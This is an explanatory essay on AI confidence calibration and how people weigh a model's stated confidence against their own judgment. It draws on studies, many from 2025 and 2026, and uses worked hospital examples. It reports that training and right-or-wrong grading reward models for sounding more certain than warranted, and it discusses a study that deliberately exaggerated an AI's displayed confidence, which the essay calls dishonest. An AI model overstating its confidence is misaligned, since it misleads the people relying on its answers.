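A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, calculates a probability for each category and outputs the most probable one. The 90% beside "no pneumothorax" in the X-ray example would typically be such a probability. Modern neural networks tend to produce probabilities that are too high, but developers can correct them fairly easily by comparing the program's past probabilities with what happened. If answers marked 90% were right only 70% of the time, they display 70% instead. Nizri, Azaria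 and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, made a similar correction to a network that forecasts rain. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, while its accuracy stayed just under 80%.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Users don't usually see these probabilities, but researchers can use them to measure the model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, they can look up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) also measured confidence on open questions by asking the model whether the answer it had just given was true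 or false and taking the probability of "true".

Users can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, so the number may not match the token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues report that earlier research found these percentages less accurate than confidence read from inside the model.

Most people don't ask a chatbot how confident it is, so they judge from its prose. Steyvers and colleagues give an invented example in which a model's answer has a token probability of 46%, but a reader of its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right. They offer two possible reasons why prose may sound more confident than the token probabilities justify. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between alternative answers, and people tend to choose long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after its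 answer, so once it has written "C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, whether the probability of C was 46% or 99%. Their experiments didn't test either idea. Whatever the cause, a hospital that checks only a chatbot's token probabilities will learn little about how confident the answers sound to its doctors.

### How training and grading reward sounding sure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can start out calibrated and then lose its calibration. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. This tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If they were systematically too high for some group of texts, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training lowers them.

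Calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that it could use to work them out.

Developers then turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

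Kalai and colleagues object mainly to how language models are graded. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this rule. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are therefore training it to guess.

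They propose that each test should state a *confidence target*, *t*, in its instructions. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn nothing, but a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model gains half a point on average by giving an answer that is 95% likely to be right, and loses one point by giving an answer that is 80% likely to be right. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that an error does in real use, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user.

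Their argument explains the guessing better than it explains the confident tone. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that answered "30 September, but I'm probably wrong" would score the same as one that expressed no doubt, as long as the grader accepted the date. Human preferences are a more direct cause of the tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and models trained on those ratings pick up the preference. Developers who train models this way are in effect pursuing the confidence goal, whether or not they mean to. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar account by Xie and colleagues, in which models that learn by imitating example texts tend to stay calibrated, while models that learn from rewards become overconfident.

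Measuring calibration doesn't necessarily change these incentives. Scale Labs publishes results for Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests with right-or-wrong grading. It calculates each model's calibration error from the model's stated confidence but ranks the models by accuracy, so a developer who wants to top the list has no reason to improve calibration.

### How well calibrated current models are

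In measurements from 2026, the confidence that models state ranges from very reliable to useless, depending on the model and the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has since followed with stronger models, was overconfident, stating about 98% confidence but answering correctly about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%, so users could do little to pick out the wrong ones by their confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, and was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

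The gap was much larger in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model gave itself a 62% chance of resolving a conjecture on average, but resolved about 10%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), was 0.351. A perfect score is 0, and stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Still, the model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved, so its ranking had some value to a mathematician deciding where to look first.

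*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence when asked to name the author of a text. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, although it was right only 5% of the time.

Stated confidence can also be useless for judging whether a particular answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on identifying which answer came from a teenager. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or misleading. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model the researchers had asked. The task is very narrow, but a user with an unusual question can't easily know whether the model's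 confidence is just as unreliable for that question.

Models that carry out tasks on a computer also need to estimate their chances of success before they start. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on command-line tasks when it had seen only the task description. GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 percentage points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

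The most encouraging figures come from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tested somewhat older models on mathematical proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average calibration errors of 12 or 13 percentage points, and the other models had larger errors. GPT-5.2's error was less than one point when it stated its highest level of confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best calibrated even though its accuracy was only 41%.

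None of these tests involved X-rays or cockpits. The differences between tasks are also too large for a hospital to assume that a model well calibrated on one kind of question will be well calibrated on another.

### What readers think a model knows

Even informative token probabilities don't help people who can't see them. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its token probabilities. Some participants got multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others got trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

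When the models wrote explanations in their usual style, readers thought the answers more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, including many low-confidence ones, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident. But that doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the token probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

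In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of each answer, in a long explanation, a short one or a statement with no reasons. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, and also when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, but the extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore make users feel surer just by making the model write more.

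Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording reflected its token probabilities. They reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording always matched its probabilities.

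But the matched wording didn't improve people's own decisions. Participants with multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Few of them had the specialist knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. A doctor who learns that an answer is doubtful is better placed, because she may have knowledge the AI lacks, and if not, she can order a test.

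### When confidence agrees with correctness

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a much larger benefit in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where its confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

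Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" in an unusual way. They called a puzzle calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence (seven puzzles). The remaining five had medium confidence. But a single case can't show whether an AI is calibrated. If 80% counted as "high" confidence, this method would label every error of an AI perfectly calibrated at 80% as miscalibrated. The study compares cases where the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right with cases where it was misleading, so it tests discrimination more than calibration.

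People followed confident advice more readily than hesitant advice, which helped them when the confident advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The study's measure of automation bias, which covers people who start with the right answer and then see wrong advice, was 0.46 for high-confidence puzzles and 0.14 for low-confidence ones. It was also 0.46 for miscalibrated puzzles and 0.14 for calibrated ones, because wrong advice counted as miscalibrated exactly when its confidence was high.

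Puzzle difficulty and practice may also account for some of the 18-point difference, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Each group contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order.

The participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Calibrated advice averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09, a much smaller difference. A developer who relied on such ratings would have much more reason to make an AI sound sure than to make its confidence informative.

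Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied the AI's discrimination directly. They assigned each of 110 people to one of five AIs. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could revise their own. Each participant did this 100 times and learned the correct answer each time. Discrimination in the table is measured by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers, as before, so 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

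| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy alone | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI that was 55% accurate led to better decisions than three of the four that were 66% accurate, because its users could tell when to ignore it. Suppose a user is right 55% of the time, regardless of whether the AI is right. If she always knew when the 55% accurate AI was wrong, she would follow it in the 55% of cases where it was right and answer 55% of the rest correctly herself, for a joint accuracy of about 80%. If she used a 66% accurate AI and couldn't tell which of its answers or her own were right, her best option would be to follow it every time, for an accuracy of 66%.

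Li and Steyvers also work out the best way to use an AI's confidence. The user should follow the AI when its answer, given its stated confidence, is more likely to be right than her own. Suppose an AI is right 66% of the time, and its right answers are three times as likely as its wrong ones to come with a stated confidence of 70%. An answer with that number then has a chance of being right of

(0.66 × 3) / (0.66 × 3 + 0.34 × 1) ≈ 85%,

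so a user who is right 55% of the time should follow it. If its wrong answers were three times as likely to come with that number, the chance would be only about 39%, and she should keep her own answer. The number 70 doesn't appear in the calculation, so the AI's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated as long as she knows how often each number accompanies right and wrong answers.

Discrimination is harder for developers to fix than calibration. Relabeling 90% as 70% can correct calibration, but it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. Changing that order typically requires altering the model or its training.

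Better discrimination may bring only modest gains in practice. The language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, and in the dot experiment, joint accuracy was only two points higher with an AI at 0.76 than with one at 0.50. The large gains came at 0.99, which few real systems are likely to reach on hard problems.

### Can overstated confidence help?

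These experiments suggest that an AI should be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, but they don't show how confident it should be overall. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people can make better decisions when an AI exaggerates its confidence.

The study's participants chose between two possible answers to questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw where the AI's advice fell on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The advice was really the average response of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. Participants knew this accuracy rate but never found out whether individual answers were right.

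In the first round, people changed their response only about half the time after seeing the advice. The researchers trained a model to predict this behaviour and used it to search for the display that would lead to the best final decisions. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and looked for the best values of α and β in

log-odds of displayed confidence = α × log-odds of original confidence + β.

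If both α and β were 1, for example, the display would show 60% as 80% and 90% as 96%.

The researchers then randomly showed new participants either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Among UK participants, who judged paintings and cities, joint accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). US participants also did better with exaggerated confidence on nearly all of the four tasks.

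Exaggeration helped because people were relying too little on good advice. The AI was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while people working alone were right on 64% to 73%, so anything that made them follow the AI more often was likely to raise their accuracy. The UK gain was largest for paintings, where the AI's advantage was also largest. In the researchers' simulations, the gain rose from 0.7 points with an AI that was 75% accurate to 3.1 points with one that was 85% accurate.

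Like other kinds of reassurance, exaggeration could backfire when the AI is less accurate than its users, or when users know better in some cases. In the example with α and β equal to 1, exaggeration shrinks the gap between a doubtful answer and a firm one from 30 points to 16, so a specialist would find it harder to see which cases need her own judgment.

This result is compatible with that of Fregosi and colleagues, although they present the two as partly at odds. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the AI's confidence without changing how its answers ranked by confidence, so the more confident answers were still more likely to be right. In Fregosi's miscalibrated cases, the wrong answers were the ones with high confidence.

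But exaggerating an AI's confidence is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people, and they say that their methods aren't currently suitable for practical use. Exaggeration can also spoil decisions that the experiment didn't include. A doctor, for example, uses an AI's confidence to decide both whether to accept its diagnosis and whether to order another test. In the earlier example, where an error did 20 times as much harm as a check, she should check whenever her confidence is below 95%. If the display turns a true 90% into 96% and she believes it, she may accept the better diagnosis but wrongly skip the test. Participants in the experiment knew the AI's accuracy but received no feedback on their own accuracy. Telling them that the AI was more accurate than they were might have brought some of the same benefit without misleading them.

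Nizri and colleagues altered displayed confidence for a different reason: to offset the way people misperceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If 90% feels like 80%, a display meant to convey 80% should show 90%. The researchers tried this with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and with 175 people judging loan applications.

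Ordinary calibration made no clear difference to how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. The original probabilities were off by only about 9 points on average for rain and 6 for loans, so there was little to correct, and the result doesn't show that calibration is unimportant. When Nizri and colleagues added the adjustment based on prospect theory, decisions followed the predictions more closely, but people's trust ratings didn't change. The researchers measured how closely people followed the model, not how often they were right, so their findings don't show that the adjusted display led to better decisions.

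### Learning to read skewed confidence

People can partly make up for an AI's poor calibration by learning how often it is right at each level of stated confidence, but some distortions are harder to correct than others. In *Learning to Trust* (March 2026), Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in an animation. All the colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants made 50 judgments and found out after each one whether they were right. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was skewed in different ways.

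| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Not skewed | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence almost completely, and ended up doing as well as people whose AI had no skew. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the beginning and 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The researchers defined failing to learn as getting no more than 60% of the last 20 judgments right.

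The researchers explain the difference with a simple model of how people turn stated confidence into belief:

log-odds of belief that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence.

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is the weight a person gives the AI's confidence. To correct for an overconfident AI, people mainly have to lower *b*. In the model, people initially treated a stated 50% as about 65%, and by the end those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%. To correct for reversed confidence, people have to make *w* negative, and so give up the assumption that a more confident adviser is more likely to be right. Those who failed to learn ended with a *w* close to zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence without discovering that they could use it in reverse.

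The conditions for learning were unusually good. Participants received immediate feedback and had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The AI's confidence was also so informative that someone who used it perfectly could have judged 97% of cases correctly. With similar feedback, the people in Vodrahalli's experiment might have learned to discount the exaggeration, and its benefit might have faded.

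The skew also stayed the same throughout the experiment, whereas a real model's can change with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on one set of questions and was right about 82% of the time, while the related Sol Ultra stated an average of 62% on open conjectures and was right about 10% of the time. A user who had learned how much to adjust for one task would adjust by the wrong amount on the other. Even on a single task, someone who asked GPT-5.6 Sol many similar questions could learn to read each 98% as 82%, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check, because nearly all of them came with about the same number.

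## What calibrated trust requires of the system and the user

A user needs to know how reliable an AI's confidence is, and she also has to weigh it against her own opinion. Ideally, when she and the AI disagree, she should follow whichever is more likely to be right, given all the information they have between them. This rule is hard to apply because neither has all of the other's information, and they usually exchange only an answer and a percentage.

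### Why the higher percentage doesn't settle it

A tempting shortcut is to side with whoever is more confident. In the pneumothorax example, the radiologist put the chance of a pneumothorax at 70% and the AI's output was 90% for "no pneumothorax", so the shortcut favours the AI. Suppose that half of the patients who get this X-ray have a pneumothorax, and that her errors and the AI's are unrelated. The two opinions then combine as

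odds of a pneumothorax = (her odds × the AI's odds) / odds before either opinion = (7/3 × 1/9) / 1 = 7/27,

which is a chance of about 21%. She should side with the AI and be 79% sure.

At a hospital where only one such patient in ten has a pneumothorax, the odds before either opinion are 1/9. The AI's odds are also 1/9, so the two cancel and her 70% stands. The AI's 90% is what she would expect for any such patient there, while her 70% comes from something on the image. She should therefore keep her own answer, although the same percentages justify a different decision at the other hospital.

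### Four requirements

To follow the ideal rule, the user and the system need four things between them:

- The AI's confidence must discriminate between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.
- The AI's confidence must be calibrated for the kind of case at hand, or she must know how to correct it for that kind of case.
- Her self-confidence must carry information. If she is as sure of her errors as of her correct judgments, she can't tell when she has something to add.
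- She needs a sound way to combine her confidence with the AI's, which includes knowing how far the two rest on the same evidence.

The value of discrimination depends on how the user and the AI compare in accuracy. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the joint accuracy of a user and an AI when the user applies the ideal rule perfectly and is equally likely to be right in every case. The table shows the results for a user who is right 75% of the time, paired with each of the two AIs from the earlier hospital example.

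| AI's accuracy | Joint accuracy, discrimination 0.50 (chance) | Discrimination 0.76 | Discrimination 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 65% | 75% | 79% | 89% |

Moderate discrimination adds four points with the weaker AI but only one with the better AI, which the user should nearly always follow anyway. A user who can only guess gains nothing from discrimination, because she should follow the AI every time.

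People's confidence can be a weak signal of whether they are right. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants received guidance from humans or an AI and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. In both groups, confidence distinguished right judgments from wrong ones only slightly. Meta-d′, which measures this ability and is zero when confidence carries no information about correctness, averaged 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance. Because participants had help, their ratings may not reflect how well they could judge their unaided work. A well-calibrated AI won't necessarily improve people's calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices became better calibrated after they saw a classifier's overly cautious probabilities, but not after they saw well-calibrated ones.

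Even people who have all the relevant information tend to combine it badly. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 people to judge which way dots were moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The researchers modelled most of the advisers on the participant's own record and then changed one feature, making one adviser, for example, 20 points more accurate than the participant and another 20 points less confident. For each judgment, the researchers calculated the best possible final answer from what the participant knew.

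In one experiment, participants relied more on some advisers than on others, which generally helped them, but they fell well short of the accuracy they could have reached. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and failed to apply what they knew about an adviser overall to individual cases. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants both their own characteristics and the adviser's, and the errors persisted. The shortfall was particularly large with better advisers. Telling users how accurate they and the AI are may therefore be necessary for calibrated trust but isn't enough to produce it.

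### Calibrated for which patients?

An AI can be calibrated over all patients but badly wrong about the ones a particular doctor sees. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of disease, and 800 of them are ill. If the group includes 900 adults, 750 of them ill, and 100 children, 50 of them ill, the true rates are 83% for adults and 50% for children. A paediatrician who relies on the 80% figure will overestimate the children's risk by 30 percentage points, even though the developer's calibration figures are accurate.

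Calibration can be checked separately for children, but a child with asthma who was born prematurely belongs to several groups, and the rate of disease may differ in each. The probability for one person therefore depends on the group chosen, and the data alone don't determine which group is right. This is called the *reference-class problem*. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely but contain fewer past cases. If a hospital has seen ten such children and five were ill, the true rate could easily be 30% or 70%.

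*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of calibration, which is always relative to some way of grouping cases. If all cases form one group, the weather forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated. If each group contains only cases that look identical to the predictor, calibration means stating the true probability for every case. *Multicalibration*, which lies between these extremes, requires calibration in many groups at once, such as children, people with asthma, and children with asthma. Computer scientists introduced it to make predictions fair to different groups of people.

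A developer can use patient records to identify which patients are children or have asthma. Patients the doctor had doubts about are also a group, but the records don't usually show who they are.

### When a higher score means less disease

Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 60% chance of having a disease and another 100 an 80% chance. In the first group 60 are ill, and in the second 80 are, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The doctor has information that the AI lacks, and for each patient she is either sure the patient is ill or doubtful.

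| AI's score | Doctor's view | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Sure | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | Doubtful | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| 80% | Sure | 75 | 70 | 93% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 25 | 10 | 40% |

Her judgment is also informative. Of the patients she is sure about, 91% are ill, compared with 51% of the others. Yet among the patients she is unsure about, those with the higher score are less likely to be ill.

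An ordinary explanation for this could be that the AI's score depends heavily on a blood marker that a common drug also raises. At a score of 60%, the doctor's doubt may mean only that she has found nothing decisive, but at 80% it may mean that she knows the patient takes the drug, which isn't in the AI's data.

If treating a healthy patient does as much harm as leaving an ill one untreated, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. She should therefore treat everyone except the 25 doubtful patients with a score of 80%, which is right for 145 of the 200 patients. But few doctors would think to treat a doubtful patient with a score of 60% while leaving a doubtful patient with a score of 80% untreated.

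If she treats more readily as the AI's score and her own confidence rise, her best option is to treat all 200 patients, which is the right decision for 140 of them. Treating only the patients she is sure about gives the right decision for 137. She could have treated everyone without consulting the AI or examining anyone, so she gains nothing from the AI's score or her own opinion, even though the score is calibrated and her opinion is informative.

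### Aligning the AI's confidence with the user's

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations like this one. In each, the AI is perfectly calibrated and the outcome is at least as likely when the user is more confident of it. Yet every policy of acting more readily as either the AI's or the user's confidence rises is worse than the best available policy. The AI's calibration holds on average over the doctor's levels of confidence, but it needn't hold within each level. In the example, 80% is the average across patients whose true rates are 93% or 40%. More training on the same kind of data wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the theorem covers even an AI that states the exact probability given all the data it has.

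The theorem doesn't imply that calibrated scores always mislead. In the example, the reversal matters only if the doctor's threshold for treatment lies between 40% and 55%. That threshold is

harm of a needless treatment / (harm of a needless treatment + harm of a missed disease).

If missing the disease is four times as harmful as treating needlessly, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. She should then treat everyone, and the reversal does no damage.

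Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call someone who acts more readily as confidence rises "rational", which is debatable. A doctor who had the table above could rationally leave the 25 patients untreated. But a doctor without it would have to discover the pattern herself, and people seem to be bad at this. She would have to notice a reversal that applies only when she is in doubt. In the earlier experiment, confidence was reversed in every case, and many participants still never learned to use it.

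Reversals also occur in real data. The researchers analysed 15,063 predictions that Vodrahalli's group had collected from 471 Americans on its four tasks. They looked for cases in which an outcome was less likely even though both the person and the AI were more confident of it. They found one such reversal for city photographs and more for the other tasks. The largest, for incomes, was about 30 percentage points. Participants still adjusted their confidence in line with the AI's, whatever their initial confidence. The city photographs, which had the fewest reversals, were the only task where participants' final confidence separated the two outcomes better than the AI's did. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

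Their remedy is to align the AI's confidence with the user's. The two are aligned if an outcome never becomes less likely when one or both of them become more confident of it. Some policy of acting more readily as confidence rises is then optimal, and if alignment is slightly off, some such policy is still close to optimal. One way to align them is multicalibration, with the user's levels of confidence as the groups. The doctor states her view before she sees the score, and the system then shows her the rate of disease among past patients with the same score and the same view. In the example, the scores of 60% and 80% for doubtful patients would become 55% and 40%. She could then treat everyone with a score above 50% and be right about 145 patients.

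This requires records of the doctor's confidence and the true outcomes, and more records if she uses more levels of confidence. The records may go out of date. Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the AI's, so a doctor who says she is "sure" after a year with the system may not mean the same thing by it as she did at the start. The doctor also has to know that the new score already includes her doubts. If she sees 55% and lowers it because she is doubtful, she counts her doubts twice, leaves 80 patients untreated, and her correct decisions fall back to 137.

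*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. When participants first guessed the less likely colour, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

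The groups had seen different cards, so alignment may not account for the whole difference. A fairer test of the remedy kept the selection of cards the same and used multicalibration to change only the AI's displayed confidence. The largest reversal shrank from 20 points to 12, and people chose the more likely colour about two points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the better one but weak otherwise. The researchers expect a finer adjustment to help more, but the measured benefit so far is small.

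Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Without it, a doctor with four levels of self-confidence who uses an AI with 100 possible scores may have to learn the right decision separately for each of 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four cut-offs, one AI score for each level of her own confidence, above which she should treat.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, turn this intuition into mathematics. They measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total loss over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. If the user has *H* levels of confidence and the AI has *B*, then in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to

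√(*H* × *B* × *T*).

With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to the order of

√(*H* × *T* × log *T*),

which doesn't depend on *B*. Without alignment, replacing an AI that has ten levels of confidence with one that has a hundred would roughly triple the worst-case bound. With alignment, the finer scale costs nothing.

The researchers then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Although the data were only partly aligned, algorithms that assumed alignment had less regret than one that didn't, except on the income task, where the violations were worst. The experiment didn't test human learners, and the algorithms saw the true outcome whatever they decided. A doctor who withholds a treatment never learns whether it would have worked, and the researchers leave that harder case for future work.

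### Two calibrated opinions can be worse than one

A hospital that combines a doctor's probability with an AI's by a fixed rule, such as averaging, can get predictions that are less accurate than either's alone, even when both are calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a fixed rule can avoid this risk only by always deferring to the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

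A small example shows why. A doctor and an AI each give 100 patients either an 80% or a 30% chance of disease:

| Doctor | AI | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 15 |

A system and its user can both be calibrated and still do worse together than either does alone. Suppose each assesses the same 100 patients, giving 50 of them an 80% chance of being ill and the other 50 a 30% chance. For each, 40 of the first group and 15 of the second are ill, so each is right about 75 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, all of whom are healthy. An estimate of 30% amounts to 70% confidence that the patient is healthy, so whoever says 80% is more confident. If they follow the more confident estimate, they will declare all 20 ill and be right about only 65 of the 100 patients. Averaging gives 55% for the disputed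 patients, with the same result.

Classifying all disputed patients as healthy would be correct for 85 patients here. But at another hospital, all 20 disputed patients might be ill, along with 30 of the 40 whom the doctor and the AI both give an 80% chance of illness and 5 of the 40 whom both give 30%. The doctor and the AI would still be calibrated and right about 75 patients each, but classifying the disputed patients as healthy would be correct for only 65. Someone who knew only the percentages couldn't tell the two hospitals apart.

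The AI's 80% is calibrated over all patients with that score, but not over those on whom the doctor disagrees. The exception is certainty. If every patient to whom the doctor gives a 100% chance is in fact ill, that remains true whatever the AI predicts. One safe arrangement is therefore to let either the doctor or the AI decide, with the other intervening only to correct obvious errors. A 95% chance isn't enough to justify intervening, and neither is feeling certain if the person is sometimes wrong.

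Peng and colleagues' theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't show that averaging usually makes decisions worse. It also applies only to fixed rules that count all errors equally. Their survey of successful methods points to two ways around it. One is for the user and the system to make independent errors, which is hard to ensure when they look at the same scan. The other is to collect data on how often each is right when they disagree. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy depends on such data.

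### What software loses when it combines the two

If people combine opinions badly, software might do it for them. Nalisnick and colleagues studied two ways of doing this and found that both lose some of what the person knows. They assumed that the person and the AI are each calibrated for some way of grouping cases. This assumption is generous to both, which makes the negative results more convincing.

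One method is to train a second model on the AI's probabilities and the person's answers. But an answer such as "ill" doesn't convey how sure the person was. If the doctor with 200 patients says "ill" about all of them, because disease is slightly more likely than not even when she is doubtful, the second model can't use her answers to distinguish between patients. It returns 80% for every patient with that score, including the 25 of whom only 40% are ill. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a similar loss occurs under much broader conditions. In their simulations, the combined predictions were calibrated for the AI's groups but off by an average of 9 to 14 percentage points for the person's groups.

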